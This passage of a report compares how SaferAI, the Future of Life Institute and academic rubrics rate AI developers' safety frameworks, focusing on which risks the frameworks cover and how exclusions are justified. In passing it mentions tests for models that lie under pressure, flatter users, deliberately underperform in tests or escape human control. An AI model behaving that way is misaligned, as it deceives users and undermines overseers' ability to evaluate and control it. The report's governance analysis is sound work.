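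Amazon also uses a simple test, limiting its framework to "severe risks that are unique to frontier AI models" and that need specialised evaluations and safeguards. The reviewers quote this passage when they score how Amazon sets priorities, but under the justification for exclusions they record finding no relevant quotes. The passage doesn't explain why manipulation fails the test, but it offers minimal justification, for which SaferAI's scale has a score of 10%.

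One of SaferAI's two main findings, that most developers don't justify their exclusions, would hold even after a generous correction of these scores. If DeepMind's justification score rose to 100%, Meta's to 50% and Amazon's to 10%, the median would still be 10%, because Microsoft, xAI, Magic and Naver would remain at 0% and Nvidia and Cohere at 10%. The coverage scores are less robust, since the median would double from 25% to 50% if Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each received 50%, like most of the others that name three domains.

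### How much the reviewers' judgement matters

One researcher first scored risk identification, and two others checked the scores for consistency between companies. The team repeated this until disagreements were minimal. This is a reasonable way to reach a consensus, but reviewers who start from a colleague's score may give a different score than they would have on their own. Having two people score separately, and reporting how often they agreed, would show how repeatable the results are.

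Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Raising the coverage score from 25% to 50% adds five points to the score for risk identification. Meta, xAI and DeepMind are within one point of each other on risk identification, so one borderline decision could change their order.

The paper also contains conflicting figures. G42's score for internal audit (checks by staff independent of the people managing the risk) is 25% in one summary, 10% in the detailed discussion and 50% in the appendix. The appendix and the main text also give different governance scores for several companies, such as 42% and 38% for G42. The risk identification scores are the same in both places, so these discrepancies don't affect the coverage results. They suggest that nobody reconciled every figure after the reviewers changed their scores.

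To SaferAI's credit, readers can find these problems because it published so much of its work. For each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for twelve companies), it gives the relevant quotations, its reasons and a suggestion for improvement. Few other reviewers let readers check a score against the sentence it was based on.

They also concede that they score whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company can do well even if it sets a threshold so high that a model would become dangerous before reaching it. The coverage score has the same weakness, because a company gets credit just for naming a risk. It could add harmful manipulation to its list and never develop a useful test for it.

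Developers may have a legal reason to write less. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so each added commitment creates some liability. The reviewers answer that frameworks are supposed to hold companies accountable in this way. That is a good answer for promises about safeguards, but it applies less clearly to justifications. A paragraph explaining why a company left out manipulation would commit it to very little, so fear of liability is a weak excuse for the 0% scores.

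### Three rounds of ratings

SaferAI first rated AI companies in October 2024. It then considered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and the system cards that describe a model's tests and safeguards. It now considers only frameworks. The reviewers made the change partly because they see a framework as a firmer commitment than a research paper. Their practical reasons were that large companies publish more than small ones, which gave them more chances to earn credit, and that model cards vary in depth even within one company.

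The change made the comparison narrower but more even. It also means a company can lose credit for good work. For example, Anthropic described open-ended adversarial testing in a 2022 paper, but its framework did not include it. The reviewers could not tell whether Anthropic still did this testing, so they gave no credit for it.

SaferAI published a second round of scores in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that this round used 65 criteria and a scale from 0 to 100%. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic's and DeepMind's scores had fallen since October 2024, and OpenAI had passed DeepMind to take second place.

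Before those falls, SaferAI had changed what it counted, and the two companies had loosened some of their commitments. Both changes probably lowered the scores, but it isn't possible to tell from the totals how much each contributed. Campos said at the time that Google scored low, despite some good safety research, because it made few solid commitments in its policies. Under the earlier rules, that research could have raised its score.

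A comparison of July 2025 with the later paper is more reliable, because the criteria and the scale stayed the same.

| Company | July 2025 | Paper, appendix | Paper, main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 17% | 16% |

Only xAI and DeepMind updated their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working on the paper, so the one-point drops for Anthropic and Meta must come from the scoring. Anthropic's apparent drop looks like rounding. Its four dimension scores are the same in the appendix and the main text, but averaging those rounded scores gives 34.25%, while working from the individual criteria gives about 34.7%. Meta dropped a point because its score for risk analysis and evaluation is 30% in the appendix but 27% in the main table.

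xAI's fall does partly reflect a change in its framework. In August 2025, xAI replaced several firm promises with statements about what it "may" do, and the reviewers lowered the related scores. DeepMind's total stayed at 20% through a substantial revision that September, when the company added harmful manipulation to its list and made some other commitments vaguer. Gains on coverage may have cancelled losses elsewhere. Someone who followed only the totals would think that nothing had happened.

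Stelling and colleagues count their fixed method as a strength of their ratings because it lets outsiders follow a company over time. That works for ratings since July 2025, but not for comparisons with the first edition. Even among the later ratings, differences of one or two points are too small to interpret without looking at the criteria behind them.

### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored higher than Meta, DeepMind and Microsoft with a framework that SaferAI had helped write.

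SaferAI's roles as both adviser and reviewer can affect G42's score even if the scoring is unbiased. SaferAI's staff have firm views about what a good framework contains, and they would naturally have recommended the same things to G42 that they later looked for as reviewers. G42 got 90% for having a management risk committee and 90% for annual external audits. If the criteria are sound, this shows that SaferAI's advice improved the document, but it is weaker evidence that G42 manages risk better than companies that drafted their frameworks without that help.

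G42 gained less on coverage, where it received 25%, the same as Meta. It also received 25% for justification, which is higher than nine of the other companies scored. The reviewers note with approval that G42 named outside collaborators who helped it refine its list of risks, and they accept the agreement of named experts as one form of support for an exclusion. If SaferAI was among those collaborators, it gave G42 credit for consulting SaferAI. This would change G42's total by less than two points, but a reviewer who had no part in drafting the framework should have scored it.

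## The Future of Life Institute's expert grades

SaferAI scored frameworks against written rules, so readers can compare each score with the rule behind it. The Future of Life Institute relies much more on expert judgement. For its AI Safety Index, staff give a panel of researchers a long file of evidence about each company, and the panel assigns letter grades. The file covers what companies do as well as what their frameworks promise, so it shows which companies test for dangers that their frameworks leave out.

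### How the panel grades a company

The Summer 2026 edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly for how well their models performed on Arena, a public leaderboard, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model reports, company policies, research papers, benchmarks and news articles. They also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

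The staff organise this evidence under 37 indicators, each covering a particular practice or result, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten).

Seven reviewers did the grading, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each graded the areas that suited their expertise and could add comments. The institute gave them a short description of what each letter means. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires "comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations" and an F means no credible assessment. But the institute set no weights for the indicators within an area. It converted the letters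 to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, and then averaged the six area scores. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a missing risk domain lowered a company's grade. One reviewer may treat a framework's omission of manipulation as a serious fault while another ignores it. In SaferAI's scheme, by contrast, coverage always counts for 5% of the total. Fixed weights can be wrong, though, and the institute's approach lets an expert respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when choosing the indicators.

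### Four editions

In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's grades, in late 2024, a panel of seven graded six companies. According to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic got a C and the other five got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing. The institute graded seven companies in July 2025. In December 2025, according to the institute's summary, eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators. The 2026 edition added Mistral and two more indicators. The institute's home page listed no later edition in autumn 2026.

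| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The 2026 report gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its table and C+ in its text, so the score, 2.28, is the better figure to use. The institute appears to round scores down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ (2.3) and not a B- (2.7). Rounding down would give OpenAI a C, which is also the grade that Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports.

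OpenAI's apparent fall from a C+ in December amounts to 0.03 points. One reviewer can move a company's overall score by about 0.02 by changing a single grade by a full letter if all seven reviewers grade that area, or by about 0.04 if only four do. The panel also lost one member and gained another between editions, so a difference this small means very little.

Larger changes in score are hard to interpret too. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in 2025 and then fell by more than half, even though the company had no published framework at any point. Changes in the indicators, the evidence or the panel probably explain some of these swings.

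### Where coverage affects the grades

Three of the six areas are relevant to which risks a company covers. The table also lists current harms, an area that includes dangers most frameworks leave out.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | C |
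| Meta | C- | D+ | F | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The safety frameworks area has four indicators, and only one of them, risk identification, deals with coverage. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute split that indicator into the same three parts that SaferAI uses. For each company, staff summarised the risks its framework named and how the company had chosen them. They noted, for example, that Google DeepMind attributed its choice to "early research" without describing a formal method. Reviewers could see each company's list of risks, but it was a small part of what they had to judge.

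In their comments on the 2026 frameworks, the experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause development, and they objected to vague thresholds and to unclear authority inside the companies. They said less about which risks the frameworks cover. When METR compared the three leaders' frameworks in December 2025, Google DeepMind's covered the widest range of risks, yet the experts gave it the lowest grade of the three. The institute did list that framework's coverage of manipulation and misalignment as progress.

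Low grades in this area are easy to misread, because four of the nine companies have no framework. Two of those four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, still got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, scored only one step higher. A reader who saw only the grades might think Alibaba had published a slightly weaker framework than xAI's.

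The risk assessment area concerns the tests companies ran on their current leading models, regardless of what their frameworks promised. It gives the most direct evidence of which risks companies cover in practice.

The existential safety grade covers a company's plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, and its support for safety research. It helps show whether a company that names loss of control as a risk has a credible response to it. No company scored above a D+, although the report's text gives the highest grade as C-. Reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and earned their higher grades through research and help for outside researchers. The institute praised Meta for adding provisions on loss of control to its framework but still gave it a failing grade.

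### Which dangers the companies tested for

The grading sheet for risk assessment has five headings, and staff filled them in from the companies' reports on one model each.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
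| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | None reported | Limited | Limited |

xAI's entries for misalignment and manipulation rest on the same two tests, one of whether the model lies under pressure and one of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The other four companies reported no real assessment under any heading. Z.ai published a score on a cyber benchmark, but as a sign of its model's skill.

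Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tested for manipulation, but only Google DeepMind had set a threshold for the results. Anthropic ran two simulated influence campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to polarise a country's politics, and concluded that the model would still need a person to direct most of the steps. The sheet marks a framework decision as "not applicable" because no threshold depended on this finding, so Anthropic would have been free to decide how to respond to a more worrying result. Google DeepMind measured how far its model changed people's beliefs compared with a method that didn't use AI. The highest odds ratio was 3.6, below the alert threshold at which the company's framework would have applied.

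A framework can therefore understate what a company tests. The sheet can also miss tests, since "not mentioned" means only that staff found no public report of one. The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice and that it can't verify what companies claim.

Assessing one model per company also leaves out tests on earlier models. The report criticises every company for running no human uplift trial on its leading model, which one reviewer called "a big threat vector". The criticism is accurate, but Anthropic had run two such trials on Claude Opus 4.6, the version before the one the panel assessed, so its practice looks less extensive than it was a few months earlier.

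### What the reviewers thought of the lists

One panellist complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities", with "no discussion of how risks are chosen", and called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". According to the report, this narrow focus lets companies market their products as safer than others when they differ very little on the largest risks.

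The complaint about how companies choose risks is fair for the reports they publish with new models, which mostly present results, but it is too strong if it also covers their frameworks. The institute's own Winter 2025 sheet describes Meta's four tests for including a risk, OpenAI's five, and the outside experts Anthropic consulted before it left persuasion out. It would be more accurate to say, as SaferAI found, that companies publish general tests but rarely explain how each excluded risk fails them.

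Reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", but one objected that its framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk", and the panel found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. The report also faults Meta for omitting manipulation evaluations. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including the lack of any data on automated AI research, and the institute recommended that xAI start testing for it.

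Two reviewers singled out OpenAI as having the broadest coverage of risks. OpenAI also had the highest score for risk assessment, 2.54, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered more headings, and the grading sheet shows the same gap on manipulation for OpenAI as for Meta. The report criticised Meta for this omission and should have criticised OpenAI too. The reviewers may have been thinking of the variety of tests within each heading, since OpenAI reported seven internal tests for biology and chemistry alone, or of the five outside organisations that tested GPT-5.5. Those are good reasons to praise OpenAI's testing, but they don't make its list of risks longer.

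The panel also identified a gap concerning the period when a company's staff use a model before its release. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model finished only after some broad internal use, so the findings came too late to inform that use. The report describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, but the report's own sheet records that Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use.

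### Harms that the frameworks leave out

The institute's list of dangers is much longer than any developer's because it includes current harms. Four of the nine indicators in the current harms area are sets of benchmarks that test models for problems such as discrimination, violent content, privacy leaks and dishonesty. Three more cover watermarks on AI-generated content, the privacy of users' conversations, and protection against users who retrain a model to strip out its safeguards.

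The institute added the last two indicators in 2026. One records serious incidents involving a company's products and how the company responded. Reviewers mentioned lawsuits linking chatbots to suicides, including one by Adam Raine's family against OpenAI, and reports that xAI's Grok had produced sexual images of minors. The other covers military use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on such use between 2024 and 2026.

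These additions didn't obviously lower the leaders' grades. Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI a C- for current harms in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, and both did slightly better in July. Because the indicators have no fixed weights, reviewers can apply them unevenly. They explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements", although xAI had committed itself to supplying armed forces "without ideological constraints". Anthropic still got the best grade in the area.

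Even this longer list is incomplete. The institute says the list probably understates the harm done by current systems, and that it can't yet compare some things well, including psychological dependence, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental harm.

### Should these harms count against a framework?

A company that writes its own framework also chooses the harms by which others will judge it. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Dozens of suicides to which a product contributed would fall far below that threshold, and a steady stream of smaller frauds might too. Families allege that products have already contributed to some suicides, while most of the harms in the frameworks are still forecasts. It would be strange to call a company careful for preparing for an engineered pandemic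 if it ignores people its product is hurting now.

The case against is that capability thresholds suit only some dangers. They work for help with weapons, which weak models can't give and stronger ones might, but they work poorly for a chatbot that encourages a distressed user, because ordinary models can do that and the remedies lie in product design, age checks and monitoring. The Future of Life Institute gives a similar reason in its grading sheet for testing dangerous capabilities separately. It contrasts frontier threats, which need deliberate foresight, with routine risks, "where market forces often suffice". The lawsuits over suicides suggest that this view of market forces is too optimistic, but they also show that a harm outside the framework can still have legal consequences.

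The second argument is better for grading a framework, and the first is better for grading a company. The institute mostly separates the two by grading incidents in their own area. The separation is incomplete because every panellist received the evidence for all six areas, and the remark about "the reality of risks (including death)" concerned risk assessment. A reviewer angry about the suicides could have marked a company down in several areas, which is impossible to check because the reviewers' grades are confidential.

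The criticisms of Meta and xAI don't depend on this dispute. The threshold method suits both manipulation and automated AI research, and competitors already test for them. Meta and xAI need a reason for leaving these risks out other than that the method doesn't apply.

After coming last, Mistral made the broader objection that the report's framework didn't suit its way of developing models, as it told the news agency AFP, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so some indicators, such as protection against retraining, are bound to count against it. But a company that can't withdraw a model after release has more reason to test it beforehand, and Mistral promised a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral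 "many, many times" about the survey.

Replies to the previous edition were more general. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it tests its models rigorously and shares its frameworks and evaluations. The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported that a Google DeepMind spokesperson promised to keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities" and that xAI sent what seemed to be an automated message, "Legacy media lies". None of these statements defended a company's choice of risks.

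### How far the Index confirms SaferAI's findings

Because the institute borrowed SaferAI's four dimensions and used its evidence, the two reviews were likely to agree about frameworks. They ranked the companies in nearly the same order, differing only over Google DeepMind and Meta. If SaferAI had overlooked a passage or left an important topic out of its criteria, the panel could easily have repeated the mistake.

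The panel's disagreement with SaferAI about Google DeepMind is more interesting because it arose despite their common material. It fits the earlier finding that SaferAI's rules, applied consistently, would have given Google DeepMind more credit for its reasons. But both companies had published new frameworks by 2026, so the panel may have been judging different documents.

The institute also has positions of its own. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company that disagrees with the call can lose marks. A company can also lose marks for not answering the institute's survey. Both indicators count toward information sharing, so they affect the overall score but not the grades for frameworks or risk assessment.

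The risk assessment sheet is the best part of the Index for readers who want evidence about coverage that is less dependent on SaferAI. Staff compiled it from the companies' model reports and survey answers, and readers can check each entry against the report it came from. It supports one of SaferAI's criticisms, that companies neglect manipulation. Of the five companies with substantial testing, two reported no testing for manipulation and a third reported very little.

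## Academic rubrics and comparisons

Researchers at universities and policy institutes have studied how a developer should choose the risks its framework covers, how older industries make that choice, and what the framework then requires the developer to do. They have mostly avoided ranking companies. Most of their work is in preprints or institutional papers, and peer-reviewed research from 2026 on the frameworks' coverage is hard to find.

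### A rubric with no grade for coverage

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria for judging the frameworks, each with a few indicators to guide the grader. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, wrote it when only four companies had published frameworks. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to do the grading, so that companies would not "grade their own homework".

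| Criterion | Question for the grader | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | 3 |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty, including risks that nobody foresaw? | 4 |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | 3 |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | 4 |
| Empowerment | Do the staff responsible have enough resources and independence? | 2 |
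| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | 3 |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties review the framework and its use? | 2 |

Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F. An A means that the framework fully satisfies the criterion and could be improved only marginally. A C means that it satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement. A D means that it satisfies the criterion only in part and needs major improvement, and an F means that it fails completely. Alaga and colleagues advise against combining the letters into one grade. A framework with Fs for credibility and robustness would probably protect nobody, but if it had As for everything else, it would average between a B and a C.

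None of the 21 indicators measures which risks a framework leaves out. Graders consider coverage indirectly, mainly under credibility, where they look at the evidence behind a company's choice of threat models. Under transparency, they check whether the company describes how it identifies risks and gives its reasons. Under robustness, Alaga and colleagues want companies to keep revising their frameworks, because companies may fail to foresee some risks.

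A framework that ignores a catastrophic risk can't keep that risk at an acceptable level, however good its other safeguards are, so a serious omission should lower the credibility grade. But graders who follow the indicators will examine the causal pathways that the company describes, from a model's abilities to a harm and from a safeguard to preventing that harm. An omitted risk has no such pathway, so graders have to notice the omission without help from the indicators.

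Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric: a survey, ideally of more than 20 independent experts; a Delphi study, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and then grade again; and an audit. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven graders resembles the survey. If a framework omits a risk, only an auditor with access to confidential documents could find out whether the company had considered that risk and rejected it for reasons it never published.

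### An illustrative grade for OpenAI

The grades in Alaga and colleagues' paper are for invented frameworks. The assessment below is only an illustration of how their credibility criterion might apply to a real decision, OpenAI's choice of risks in its April 2025 framework. A panel of experts could reasonably disagree with this assessment.

Credibility has three indicators: clear causal pathways, empirical evidence for them, and agreement among relevant experts. Alaga and colleagues treat expert agreement as weaker than empirical evidence because experts may be biased. OpenAI does fairly well on causal pathways, since it tracks a risk only if it can describe a plausible route from the model's ability to a severe harm. But the Future of Life Institute noted that the framework doesn't name the methods OpenAI uses to work out these routes. OpenAI's tests of its own models provide empirical evidence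 for including biology. OpenAI also publishes its criteria for including risks but, as Stelling and colleagues found, doesn't explain why the risks it left out fail them. It consults outside experts, which counts in its favour, though less than their agreement would.

On this reading, OpenAI earns about a C for the risks it includes and a D for its exclusions. The rubric has only one grade for credibility, which must also cover thresholds, tests and safeguards. A reader who saw a C would not know the exclusions were the weak part unless the graders also published their reasons.

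### Lists of risks and procedures for finding them

In February 2025, when the Seoul signatories were due to publish their frameworks, the UK AI Security Institute offered them a guide, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025). It summarises what companies, governments and researchers then thought a good framework should contain, starting with risk identification and assessment, followed by mitigation and governance. The paper describes these practices as emerging and as a starting point for discussion, so a company that departs from them has not broken an agreed standard.

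Developers' practices for identifying risks were informal. Citing Buhl and colleagues and METR, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists the practices developers mention as workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting. The paper, which proposes a method from safety engineering, found no description of a systematic method in the frameworks. An informal workshop can still produce a sensible list of risks, but outsiders can't tell which dangers the participants discussed and rejected, and which never came up.

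*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. These include ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO 14971, which applies to medical devices. Such standards set out a procedure for identifying risks without specifying which risks a company should find. The company considers where harm could come from, what events could follow, whom they would affect, and how reliable its own information is. The frameworks mostly name a set of risks in advance and say little about how the company arrived at them.

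Meta came closest to describing a procedure, with threat modelling to anticipate new risks and workshops with outside experts. OpenAI and Microsoft call their risk assessment "holistic", but Ziosi and colleagues found no clear account of what that means. They also found that companies often cite red-teaming both as a way to discover risks and as a test of safeguards. It matters which job the company gave its testers, because those trying to get past a filter on biology questions are unlikely to discover a danger outside biology.

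The memo also points out that most frameworks never define risk. OpenAI is an exception because it refers to "marginal risk", the danger a model adds compared with a baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether a framework includes a risk. For example, if fraudsters already have capable models, another model may add little danger even while fraud keeps growing.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers combine the standards' procedures with a list of risks, rather than simply adopt the standards. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the existing ones for AI predate general-purpose models. A developer could follow ISO 31000 conscientiously and never think of testing whether a chatbot helps with pathogens, whereas a list that includes biology makes the test hard to forget. Combining the two seems right, because a list gives outsiders something definite to check, and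 a documented procedure lets them ask why the list leaves out other risks.

Three SaferAI staff, including Siméon Campos, helped write the memo, so its agreement with SaferAI's scores adds little independent support.

### Gaps that developers could close now

A low score for risk identification could mean that a company neglected an established method or that no good method exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) helps separate these explanations. The team, which again included three people from SaferAI, reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and sorted the unsolved problems into those that persist because experts disagree, because traditional methods don't fit frontier AI, or because companies haven't applied what experts already agree on.

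The paper lists five problems under risk identification and attributes only one to poor application. Many companies concentrate on what a model can do, such as help with weapons or automate AI research, and on its tendencies, such as deliberately performing badly in tests. They look less systematically at the setting in which people use the model, including the tools it can reach and the other software it controls. A model that gives mediocre advice about bank transfers is a bigger problem if a bank lets it move money than if it only answers questions in a chat window. A framework organised around abilities could miss that difference.

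Three more problems arise because traditional methods fit frontier AI badly. They deal poorly with complex interactions and unknown risks, offer little help in predicting unprecedented events, and are weak at handling harms that appear only after other companies build a model into their products. The paper finds no consensus on the remaining problem, how well safeguards work, because many safeguards are too new to have a record.

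This classification makes the very low scores SaferAI gave companies for their search for unknown risks look somewhat less damning, since the whole field is partly responsible for the failure. It doesn't excuse a company for not explaining its exclusions, because explaining them requires no new science.

The paper also lists threats to fundamental rights among the harms that capability thresholds suit poorly. A company that starts with thresholds will tend to list the risks that fit them. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and economic harm, but others doubt that such harms can be described well in risk management terms.

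A developer also can't simply copy a longer list from elsewhere. Published catalogues reduce blind spots, but the paper warns that they can seem more complete than they are. Databases of past incidents depend on voluntary reports and favour events that attracted publicity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, includes its own list of risk categories, which largely match company policies and recent laws. When checked against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, the list covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI and those that didn't cause very serious harm. This is good evidence that the list fits the severe incidents reported so far, but it provides no evidence about an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes human control, because the database could not yet contain either.

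### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much freedom OpenAI's April 2025 framework leaves the company. It uses affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for the people who use it. For example, a locked door refuses entry, while a "keep out" sign only discourages it. Coggins and colleagues sorted passages of the framework by whether they demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action.

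To measure the scope of OpenAI's framework, Coggins and colleagues compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from academic papers and research reports. The repository groups these risks into seven domains and 24 categories, ranging from discrimination and privacy to environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. The comparison showed that OpenAI's framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories and some research, without systematic evaluation, in another three. It leaves evaluation in the remaining 18 to OpenAI's discretion.

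Even the three evaluated categories are only partly covered. One category combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but the framework calls for no tests or research on lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

Some of the matches between the framework and the repository are doubtful. Coggins and colleagues credit OpenAI with evaluating "governance failure", which the repository defines as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI, because OpenAI's category of AI self-improvement mentions the danger that new abilities could outrun the company's oversight. But testing whether a model can do AI research provides almost no information about regulators. They also count "competitive dynamics" as a subject of research because the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model, but that provision isn't research into competition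 between developers. A stricter reader would count two categories as evaluated and two as researched.

OpenAI anticipated part of the complaint about scope by describing the framework as one component of a larger "safety stack". Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucination and deception, among other things, but they object that the framework gives no specific guidance on safeguards for such risks. They also reject some of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, arguing that a harm can be severe without being measurable, new or sudden.

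Their broadest conclusion, that the framework requires no evaluation at all, is less informative than it sounds because it rests partly on the framework being only a PDF. By that standard, no company's voluntary policy could require anything. Their evidence about authority inside OpenAI is stronger. The chief executive or a deputy appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides how much money and staff the work receives, and can reject the group's advice or act without it. The board can reverse these decisions afterwards. OpenAI's leaders could therefore skip an evaluation even of a listed risk without clearly breaking the framework, and a law that punishes companies for breaking their frameworks might not help.

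### Counting risks against the MIT repository

The table roughly maps the risks named in six frameworks from METR's December 2025 comparison onto the repository. For OpenAI, it counts only the tracked risks. It follows Coggins and colleagues in counting automated AI research as coverage of "dangerous capabilities". The last column gives SaferAI's score for how well each framework covers the known risks.

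| Framework | Repository categories named | Total (of 24) | SaferAI coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Weapons and cyberattacks; influence at scale; misalignment; dangerous capabilities | 4 | 75% |
| Cohere | Weapons and cyberattacks (malware); toxic content; discrimination; lack of robustness (insecure code) | 4 | 10% |
| Nvidia | Weapons and cyberattacks; influence at scale; discrimination | 3 | 25% |
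| OpenAI | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities | 2 | 75% |
| Amazon | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities | 2 | 25% |
| Meta | Weapons and cyberattacks; fraud | 2 | 25% |

None of the six frameworks names more than a sixth of the categories, and the twelve in METR's comparison together name roughly a third. By this count, Cohere's framework is as broad as Google DeepMind's and twice as broad as OpenAI's, though it is the only one of the three without capability thresholds.

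The count is misleading partly because the categories differ greatly in size. One category includes pandemics, nuclear weapons and attacks on power grids, so a company could add two domains to its framework without raising its total. The same problem affects statements about what "most" frameworks cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that most focus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. METR's entries support the claim about autonomy only if one groups automated AI research with misalignment, loss of control and autonomous replication, which gives eight of the twelve frameworks.

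Each new domain also needs threat models, tests and safeguards, so a company that adds ten domains without more staff may do all of them badly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) defends selective lists, arguing that frameworks exist for large-scale risks to public safety and national security and are especially valuable for risks that share certain features. The Forum's members write frameworks, so they have an interest in this view, but it is reasonable. Much of the repository falls outside that purpose, and a company would handle privacy leaks or unequal performance across groups better under other policies.

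A better measure would give more weight to the worst risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated all 24 risk categories. The experts expected the most severe harms between 2025 and 2030 to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Amazon each name two of these five, a much higher share than two or four out of 24. Cohere names one of the five.

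The same study gives developers reason to doubt that they have already listed every catastrophic risk. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. However, they used a low threshold for catastrophe, which was more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A slow economic harm spread over many countries could cause losses that large without resembling anything in a safety framework.

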